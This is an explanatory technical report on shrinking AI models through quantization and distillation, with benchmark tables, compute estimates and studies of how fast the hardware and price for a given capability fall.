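| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | AWQ | +0.7 | +8% | −26.8 | +276% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | GPTQ | −0.9 | +12% | −5.4 | +49% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | AWQ | −0.7 | +14% | −6.4 | +33% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | GPTQ | −0.2 | +4% | −0.1 | +19% |

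Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per benchmark, so differences of about a point are not meaningful, but the increases at 3 bits are far too large to be due to chance. Even at 4 bits, the compressed model may not finish sooner. On one benchmark it took 292 seconds, compared with 285 at 16 bits, although it generated each token faster.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Lotfi and colleagues found that rounding changes the model's predictions most where several continuations were already plausible, and that the model then produces more words such as "wait" and "alternatively". In 139 of its 265 failures, the 3-bit AWQ model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Making words like "wait" less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% across the models tested, usually without lowering accuracy.

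In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the lost accuracy to the tokens that a model is normally sure of, such as digits and operators. When they used the 16-bit model to generate only those tokens and the 4-bit model for the rest, they recovered much of the lost accuracy. Using the 16-bit model for the uncertain tokens instead helped little. Lotfi and colleagues also saw abandoned correct answers increase from 19 to 64 when weights, activations and cache were all at 4 bits. But they compared predictions token by token only for 3-bit AWQ, while *ReQAT* did so for 4-bit floating-point formats, so neither study rules out the other's explanation.

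Short tests can also miss lost knowledge. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examined small models in GGUF, a file format popular with home users. Below 4 bits, models with up to about 2 billion parameters still used rare words fluently but could no longer define them. Perplexity, the usual quick check of how well a model predicts text, detected completely broken files but not this subtler damage.

### How much can training recover?

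Quantization-aware training recovers much of this loss, although how much depends on the comparison. In *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 82.9 on three mathematics benchmarks at 16 bits and 0.8 after plain rounding to 3 bits. Training the rounded model to match the original's predictions brought the average to 73.6.

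Plain rounding is a weak baseline, though. In this study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Lotfi and colleagues also used scored 84.4 on MATH-500 at 16 bits and 71.6 with 3-bit GPTQ, which needs no training. Training raised the score to 76.2, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 78.0, recovering about half of what GPTQ had lost. Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing, because a badly damaged model produces too few correct answers to learn from.

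A model compressed to 4 bits can recover all of its lost accuracy. The *ReQAT* method reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's weights, activations and cache to 4 bits and gave it extra training in mathematics. The compressed model scored 65.9% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The original model scored 56.8% without the extra training and 65.5% with it at 16 bits, so rounding seems to have caused no measurable loss.

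Sukthanker and colleagues found that at 2 bits per weight, models compressed with the standard methods that round each weight separately fell to the level of random guessing. A codebook works better. The program replaces a block of, for example, eight weights with the number of the closest entry in a learned list. At 2 bits per weight, that number has 16 bits, enough for a list of 65,536 blocks. With a codebook and a short round of training afterwards, Phi-4-mini averaged 63.8 on seven question-answering tests, 90% of its original 71.0. On tasks where the model had to write out a solution or a program, 2-bit codebook versions kept only 51% of the original performance for Phi-4-mini and 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, but about all of it for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

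### Tests on the largest models

All the reasoning experiments so far used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the damage was generally smaller in larger models. The few tests on much larger models fit that trend. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model that needs about 640 GB at 8 bits. The 4-bit version kept 99.0% of the 8-bit version's average score on eleven Korean and English tasks, and the largest losses, about 2.5 points each, were in mathematics. Kimi-K2.5 kept 99.4% of its score in NVFP4 before Lee, Lee and Alistarh pruned it. But Moonshot AI already distributes that model with 4-bit weights, so the figure mainly reflects the loss from rounding the activations and changing the format, not the full reduction from 16 bits.

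These tests are also mostly short, and the worst damage in small models appeared in long reasoning. The best evidence about long tasks comes from models that their developers trained to run at 4 bits. In November 2025, Moonshot AI wrote on its Kimi site that it had used quantization-aware training on the experts of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, because ordinary quantization often harms models that reason at length. It reported about twice the speed, and every published benchmark score came from the 4-bit version, including scores for tasks with hundreds of steps. A 4-bit model can therefore do such work, but without 16-bit scores for comparison, we can't tell how much the rounding reduced performance.

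Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3, training it with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from the fine-tuning stage onward. It still recommends running the model on systems of 64 or more AI chips.

### A saving that comes only once

Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the memory needed for the weights by at most a factor of four. The actual reduction is smaller because the file also stores scales and keeps some parts at higher precision. Lee, Lee and Alistarh give the size of Kimi-K2.5's 4-bit file as about 595 GB, a roughly 3.4-fold reduction from 2 TB. That is too big for the 512 GB Mac Studio, which has just enough memory for the idealised trillion-parameter example.

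The number of chips may fall even less. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that needs eight chips at 16 bits and four at 8 bits to handle texts of a million tokens. At 4 bits it still runs on four chips, with more room for the cache.

Little memory is left to save below 4 bits per weight. A perfect 2-bit method would halve the memory again, and a perfect 1-bit method would halve it once more, but information theory implies that both steps add large errors. For weights that follow a bell curve, the smallest possible average squared error, as a share of the weights' variance, is 2^(−2 × bits), so each bit removed quadruples it. This minimum is 0.4% at 4 bits, 6% at 2 and 25% at 1. Sukthanker and colleagues measured about 8% for an eight-weight codebook at 2 bits, which is already close to the limit. Retraining can find weights that tolerate larger errors, but it can't make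 the remaining bits carry more information.

People will still try to shrink models, since a smaller file can let a model run on a cheaper machine. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a version of Kimi K3 with its experts stored at 2.5 bits per weight, runs on a single server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips. Moonshot AI's own release is at most 1.6 times as large.

If quantization alone cut memory fourfold every year, a 16-bit model would shrink to 4 bits per weight after one year, 1 bit after two, and a quarter of a bit after three, which would mean discarding most of the weights. Developers who release their models in 4 bits have already made the first of these cuts. If the memory needed for a given capability is to keep falling each year, the reduction must come mainly from models with fewer parameters.

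## How does distillation move capability into a smaller model?

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. That output can be the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens or only the text it has generated. A developer that starts from an existing small model can give it much of a teacher's skill at mathematics or programming with less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the teacher. However, the student usually stores fewer facts than the teacher and performs worse on unfamiliar tasks.

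### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training only the token that actually comes next counts as right, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities replace this single right answer. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss as:

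loss = −τ² × sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

Here τ is the temperature, a number that divides the logits of both models before they become probabilities. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher, τ = 1 | Student, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 2 |
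|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| jug | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| shoe | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

If the original text continues with "glass", the student's ordinary loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities exactly would have the same loss, even though this one gives "shoe" a higher probability than "jug". But the distillation loss at τ = 1 is 1.07 for this student and 0.75 for one that matches the teacher, so training on it raises the probability of "jug" and lowers that of "shoe".

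A higher temperature gives the less likely tokens more influence. At τ = 2, "jug" and "shoe" together have 46% of the teacher's probability instead of 30%. Dividing the logits also shrinks the corrections to the student, and the factor τ² roughly restores their size. Busbridge and colleagues used τ = 1 in their experiments because it produced the best students.

### Learning only from the teacher's text

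In text-only distillation, the teacher answers a set of questions and the student trains with the ordinary loss on only the tokens the teacher produced. If the teacher completed the milk sentence a hundred times, "glass" would appear about 70 times, "jug" 25 times and "shoe" 5 times, so the student can learn the same probabilities from enough text, only more slowly. The developer needs access to the teacher through a chatbot or a paid programming interface, but doesn't need its weights.

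A student model usually learns more from a token of teacher text than from a token of web text. People tend to leave the checking and false starts out of their written solutions, while a reasoning model includes them, so the student can imitate them. A developer can also discard the teacher's wrong answers. The advantage is larger when the student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, because each position then supplies a number for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers haven't settled why those numbers help so much. Busbridge and colleagues list several proposed explanations, including that the ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers carry information and that the teacher's predictions are less noisy than real text.

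### DeepSeek's students

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented an influential case of distillation in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The teacher, R1, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers, which left about 600,000 reasoning samples. It added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers and similar tasks, prepared with its earlier model V3. It then fine-tuned six open-weight student models from the Qwen and Llama families on all 800,000 samples in two or three passes, without using reinforcement learning on them.

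The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
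| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student has about a twentieth as many parameters as its teacher, R1, and came within 7.2 points of it on AIME. At 4 bits per weight, the student fits on a gaming graphics card, while R1's weights take about 336 GB. But the student needs almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The starting model also matters. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student did slightly worse on AIME than the Qwen student, which is less than half its size.

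The more informative comparison is in the last row, where DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts at each step. After more than five million attempts, the model still scored 25.6 points below the distilled version on AIME and 17 points below it on LiveCodeBench. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests one likely reason, which is that this kind of reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the outcome of an attempt, whereas a teacher gives guidance at every token. A small model also has to find a good method by chance before a reward can reinforce it. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the economical way to make a small model strong, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

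### The compute behind one student

Busbridge and colleagues divide the cost of distillation into three parts. With the rules of thumb for training and inference, their formula becomes:

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the active parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens used for distillation, and D_T is the number used to train the teacher. The three terms represent student training, teacher inference and teacher training. *DeepSeek-R1* provides the main inputs for the 32-billion-parameter student. The 804,745 distillation samples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion, and DeepSeek pretrained the teacher's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

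| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student training | 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2 or 3 passes | 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 |
| Teacher inference | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10^20 |
| Teacher training | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

The teacher's pretraining took 1,300 to 2,000 times as much compute as the student's fine-tuning. The inference figure is too low because it covers only the answers DeepSeek kept. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H800s to create the data, which would come to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP at the chips' top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips run far below that speed when generating text, so the true figure lies between these two estimates. The teacher's total should also include its later training, and all 147,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek reports for R1 would add at most 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

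DeepSeek used the same 800,000 samples to train R1 itself, so generating them took no extra compute for the students. The Qwen model had also already been pretrained, which took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, or roughly 80 to 120 times the compute of the entire fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore takes little compute only because it builds on two compute-intensive steps, generating the samples and pretraining the student. Which of these a law counts towards the student is a separate question.

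It can be hard to tell which model was the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not include them deliberately, but concedes that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly.

### When distillation pays, and when a teacher is too strong

DeepSeek already had a strong teacher. To find out when distillation makes sense more generally, Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Their formula predicts a student's loss to within about 1%:

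L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text and L_T is the teacher's. L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The terms after "L_T +" represent the student's failure to imitate the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or is trained on more text. The two factors before it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to reproduce.

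A teacher with lower loss gives the student a better model to learn from, but it is also harder to imitate. Up to a point, the benefit outweighs the difficulty and the student improves. Past that point, improving the teacher further makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. A large student can benefit from a better teacher than a small student can. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

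If the compute for training and running the teacher isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that point, ordinary training catches up. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a better student. Distillation can be the better use of compute when the teacher already exists, or when it will also serve customers or teach several students. For a student under 3 billion parameters and a budget above 10^25 FLOP, the best plan uses about as much compute to run the teacher as to train the student.

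These experiments used the teacher's full output probabilities, students trained from scratch and English web text, so the law can't be used to quantify the effect of fine-tuning like DeepSeek's. The costs still follow the same pattern, though. The large training run is expensive but each further student costs little, so a training threshold can cover the first run and miss every student that follows.

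### What has changed since R1

The main change is in whose text the student trains on. DeepSeek's students learned from R1's solutions, but in use a model has to continue its own writing, and an early slip can take it somewhere the teacher's solutions never went. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher then scores each token of it. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, give the simplest version of the loss:

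loss per token = ln of student's probability − ln of teacher's probability

If the student in the milk example writes "shoe", the loss is ln(0.25 ÷ 0.05), or 1.61, and training makes that word less likely. If it writes "jug", the loss is −1.61, and training makes the word more likely.

Developers now use distillation to combine models as well as to shrink them. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then distilled them into one model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts the number of teachers at more than ten. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each, so large that the training system kept only one at a time on its graphics chips and swapped in the others from ordinary memory. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical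 Report* (2026) describes combining the teachers' token scores with rewards for correct outcomes. The final model in these projects need not be smaller than its teachers.

Scoring a student's tokens normally requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which closed developers may withhold. *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a written solution from the outside teacher. A copy of the student reads that solution and then scores the attempts of the original student, which hasn't seen it. This turns plain text into token-by-token guidance, so withholding probabilities protects a closed developer less than it might seem to.

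Small students have also improved quickly. Epoch AI lists a score of 61% on GPQA Diamond for an 8-billion-parameter student of a later version of R1, released in May 2025, against 62% for the 32-billion-parameter student from January. Some of that gain presumably came from the newer Qwen model that the smaller student started from.

By 2026 developers were distilling agents. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) recorded 207,489 attempts by two large models to fix faults in real software projects, including about 6.8 billion tokens of the models' output. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with about 3 billion active parameters on these records, although most of the attempts had failed. One of the two large models, Qwen3.5-122B, supplied the examples without written-out reasoning. The table shows the smaller model's results without written-out reasoning, because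 it did best in that mode. The three versions of SWE-bench in the table measure the share of software issues a model resolves.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, before distillation | 51.6 | 33.5 | 28.4 |
| The same model after distillation | 61.7 | 57.1 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, a teacher | 72.0 | 68.3 | 53.6 |

R1 scored 49.2 on the Verified set, with different supporting software. Distillation closed half the gap to this teacher on Verified, about two thirds on Multilingual, and a third on Pro, the hardest of the three.

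*SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a model of the same size that scored 63.5 on Verified after training on synthetic examples followed by reinforcement learning. It reached 71.2 with extra computation at run time to guide its choice of actions, but that computation reduces the saving from using a small model.

### What students lack

DeepSeek trained its student models mostly on mathematics and programming, which made up about 92% of the tokens in the 800,000 samples. Other science made up about 1%. The smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, but it trailed GPT-4o by 16 points on both GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. A high mathematics score is therefore poor evidence of general capability in a small model.

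Rare facts are even harder to pass on. The distillation text was about 0.03% as long as R1's pretraining text, so it could have mentioned only a small part of what R1 stored. A small student also has less room for facts. R1 correctly answered 30.1% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, but DeepSeek published no SimpleQA scores for the students.

Distilled models become less reliable when the setting changes. The student model trained by Ahmad and colleagues resolved 57.1% of the Multilingual issues with one program for running agents but 48.4% with another. With the second program, it got stuck in loops in 5% to 10% of cases. About half its training examples had come from an earlier version of that program.

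Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that, during training, the teacher becomes less confident about what should follow as the student's text gets longer, so its corrections weaken as errors accumulate. Steering the student towards text on which the teacher stays confident raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.57 points, and its score on AIME problems with answers of up to 39,000 tokens by 4.92 points.

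### Does distillation only copy benchmark scores?

There is some evidence for sceptics' suspicion that students learn to do well on familiar tests without acquiring the underlying ability. Ahmad and colleagues also tested Scale-SWE-Agent, which another group had trained on about 71,000 Python examples. It resolved 59.2% of the issues on SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and 45.2% on Multilingual, but failed so often on Pro that they couldn't obtain a meaningful score. However, Ahmad and colleagues were testing a competitor, and the failures on Pro may partly reflect a mismatch with their software. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks. In its figures, the 14-billion-parameter R1 student scores 48% on GPQA Diamond, eleven points below DeepSeek's result, although the two organisations' scores for the 32-billion-parameter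 student agree almost exactly.

Leaked test questions are another possible explanation. DeepSeek took its mathematics questions for this stage only from competitions before 2023 and removed text that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but it admits that paraphrased questions could have remained. R1 solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which took place after its training, so memorised answers can't explain most of the teacher's skill.

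An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a student model picks up its teacher's habits of reasoning rather than just copying its scores. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 that other researchers had improved through reinforcement learning, and distilled it again from the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, which scored slightly higher. The small model fell back to about its level before the reinforcement learning. Almost the same thing happened when the teacher was the small model's own earlier, much weaker version. Both teachers' habits of reasoning lacked what reinforcement learning had added to the student. Students improved much more when the teacher itself had gone through further reinforcement learning.

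In *Finding the Evidence*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) studied which tokens carry these habits. Some tokens mark decisions about how to proceed with a solution, and the student is visibly unsure at these points. Others are the intermediate steps that justify a decision, where the student is often confident and wrong. Concentrating the teacher's corrections on both kinds of token improved results by up to 2.5 points in competition mathematics and 5.7 points in programming.

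Distillation therefore passes on methods of solving problems, as the coding student's gains on all three tests also suggest. But a student can come close to its teacher on the tasks in its training text while remaining well behind on harder or less familiar ones, so a single benchmark will often overstate how much of the teacher's capability the student has acquired.

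## How fast is the hardware needed for a given capability falling?

By August 2025, a model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card could match the benchmark scores of the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. This is the most direct measurement of how quickly hardware needs fall, but it is more than a year old. Other studies track prices, capability per parameter, or how far open-weight models of any size lag behind the best models. Their estimates of yearly improvement range from less than twofold to thirteenfold, largely because the researchers measured different things.

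### Models that fit on one gaming card

Epoch AI compared small open-weight models with the leading closed ones on four measures: GPQA Diamond, a science test; MMLU-Pro, a broader multiple-choice exam; the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks; and LMArena, which rates models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. For each measure, the table shows the best small-model score in Epoch AI's data and the latest record-holding closed model whose score it equalled or beat.

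| Measure | Best model for one card | Score | Closed model matched | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 74 | o1-mini (September 2024) | 62 | 10 months |
| MMLU-Pro | EXAONE 4.0 32B (July 2025) | 82 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 77 | 9 months |
| Intelligence Index | Qwen3-30B-A3B (July 2025) | 53 | o1 (December 2024) | 52 | 8 months |
| LMArena | Qwen3-30B-A3B (July 2025) | 1,382 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1,367 | 9 months |

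EXAONE 4.0, released seven months after OpenAI's o1, scored within a point of it on GPQA Diamond. The real lag is probably somewhat longer than the table suggests, given Epoch AI's warning that developers tune small open models to particular benchmarks. There doesn't seem to be a newer measurement of this kind, so the lag may have grown or shrunk since.

The same data give a rough idea of how much memory this progress saves. Epoch AI lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 narrowly beat it on both GPQA Diamond and LMArena with 27 billion parameters, a 67-fold reduction. LMArena is the better evidence here, because the GPQA scores, 36% and 31%, are both close to the 25% expected from guessing. Starting from GPT-4 also makes the reduction look larger, because it was the first model at its level and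 nobody had yet tried to reach that level with a smaller model.

Between R1 and EXAONE 4.0, a later pair of models, the hardware saving was almost entirely in memory. EXAONE 4.0 beat R1's score on GPQA Diamond six months after R1's release, with about 1/21 as many parameters. But it needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, as does the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

### How far open models trail closed ones

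Many open-weight models are far too large for a gaming card, so they lag closed models by less time than the models that fit on one. Epoch AI measures this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the closed frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the change a slight widening and compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

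Open models' four-month lag doesn't fit well with their 8-point gap. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that closed models improve in jumps. If the frontier rose ten points four months ago and an open model has since covered two of them, the open model is four months behind but still eight points short. A lag of seven months is therefore about as defensible as one of four.

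Other estimates of the lag are in the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index and found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. In the same snapshot, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so a short lag again went with a sizeable gap in ability. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn closed developers their money, whereas they thought nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work. Their judgement is about the market, but it makes the short lag harder to dismiss as an effect of benchmark tuning.

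The lag between open and closed models is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber capabilities, matched the scores closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

These lags apply to people who can afford a server or several linked desktops, since Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB even at 4 bits per weight. Someone with one gaming GPU has to wait longer.

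### What a given score costs

Price data cover a longer period than hardware data, and in more detail. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). Their careful measurements cover three years, but they think the trend goes back to 2021, based on what they call coarser evidence.

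Their best-known example is the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, it was about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3-mini, which they call o3. Just under 18 months later, it was 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. That 725-fold drop is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate, so it is not typical.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly at first, then more slowly. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the steep early fall reflects shrinking profits rather than a reduction in the hardware needed.

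Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, reached a lower figure of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, which matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

ln(cost of running the benchmark) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + b₂ × time

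Here b₂ measures how quickly cost changes at a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these models, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a modest rise. Without the restriction to unbeaten models, the GPQA figure for open-weight models was only 1.2-fold.

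Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the slowest decline among the studies' main results. Zhu linked 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores and found that the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year (1.7-fold) between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026, but the uncertainty range runs from a 17% drop to a 32% rise.

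The studies disagree mostly because they measure different prices. Zhu estimated an average across the market, including many models that a careful buyer would never choose. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price at each score. Someone who wants only a particular dangerous capability can choose the cheapest model that has it, so the faster figures are more relevant to AI regulation. However, even the cheapest offers in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than earlier studies of the cheapest models had found.

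Zhu's work also exposes a weakness common to all these studies. Leaked benchmark questions make newer models look more capable than they are, so tracking the price of reaching a given score overstates how fast the price of a given capability is falling. Zhu could check nine benchmarks for leaked questions, and six showed signs of them. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the measured rate of price decline by roughly half under one method of correcting for error.

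The best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers build larger models that reason for longer. When the researchers held the cost of each run constant, about half of the apparent progress on GPQA Diamond disappeared.

### Why a lower price need not mean less hardware

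The price per token is what a provider charges for a share of its hardware, and it can fall a long way even if running the model takes as much hardware as before. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Luna as a service, for example, so customers still depend on OpenAI's data centres however low the price.

Mixture-of-experts models widen the difference, because they reduce arithmetic but not memory. A provider with enough customers to fill large batches might charge similar prices for the trillion-parameter example and the dense 32-billion-parameter model, but a home user would need about thirty times as much memory for the first. In the data of Gundlach and colleagues, dense open models levelled off at about 60% on GPQA Diamond, and mixture-of-experts models supplied most of the cheap options above that. The researchers caution that the mixture-of-experts models were also newer and may have had other advantages.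 Still, a good part of the price decline at higher scores seems to have come with a design that doesn't reduce memory.

Prices can also fall because a provider attracts more customers and keeps its chips busier, or accepts a smaller profit. Conversely, if someone quantizes an open model from 8 bits to 4 so that it fits on a desktop computer, the minimum hardware halves, but providers' prices won't reflect this.

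### Capability per parameter

The Densing Law avoids prices altogether. Researchers at Tsinghua University proposed it as a measure of how much capability developers fit into each parameter. They start from a reference family, a series of models of different sizes that share one training method, and fit a curve relating size to benchmark score. For any other model, they read off the curve how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score. They call this its effective size, and divide:

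capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model with 4 billion parameters that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Plotting the highest density achieved by each date gives nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln(highest density) = A × time + B

The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ A, where A is the exponential growth rate. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), which borrows the method for a different purpose, gives 3.3 months from a fit to 29 open base models. The more commonly cited figure is 3.5 months. A doubling time of 3.5 months means growth of about 11-fold a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.5)), and 3.3 months means about 12-fold.

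If the trend held, a capability that takes 32 billion parameters today would take 3 billion in a year and under 280 million in two. At 4 bits per weight, the file would shrink from 16 GB to 1.5 GB and then to about 140 MB, which any phone could hold. These projections are somewhat doubtful because the law describes the densest model at each date, not a typical one, and depends on benchmark scores that any benchmark tuning or leaked questions would have inflated. The law also doesn't account for the minimum size a model needs to store the required knowledge.

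### Facts take up space

Li makes the strongest case that there is such a limit. Li used the 1,400-question test of obscure facts described earlier to estimate how scores changed over time among models of equal size, based on 100 open-weight models with known release dates. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no improvement. Under the Densing Law, they would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

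Those numbers imply that doubling a model's parameters adds about 4.5 points to its score. At the measured pace, better training would take nearly three years to add the same amount. Even at the fastest pace in the interval, it would take 14 months, four times as long as the Densing Law predicts.

The explanation comes from information theory. Li cites experiments by other researchers suggesting that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Suppose someone asks when a little-known university opened. General knowledge might narrow the answer to 500 plausible years, but choosing the right one still takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. The model can't work out those bits by reasoning, so it has to store them, which takes between two and five parameters. By this estimate, a 32-billion-parameter model can hold at most 8 to 16 GB of facts, and a trillion-parameter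 model 250 to 500 GB. One study Li cites estimated that memorising everything in Wikidata, a large public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters.

The same arithmetic limits quantization. One of those experiments suggests that a model can store 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. If a model has stored that much, a file with 2 bits per parameter can't hold all of it. This fits the earlier finding that small models compressed below 4 bits still use rare words whose meaning they have lost.

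Skills differ from facts because a method for solving equations takes up the same space however many equations the model solves. Li therefore divides a model's parameters among facts, procedures and language, and accepts that the Densing Law holds for procedures and language. Storing skills more efficiently could free some space for facts, but judging by the measurements, this has not helped much so far.

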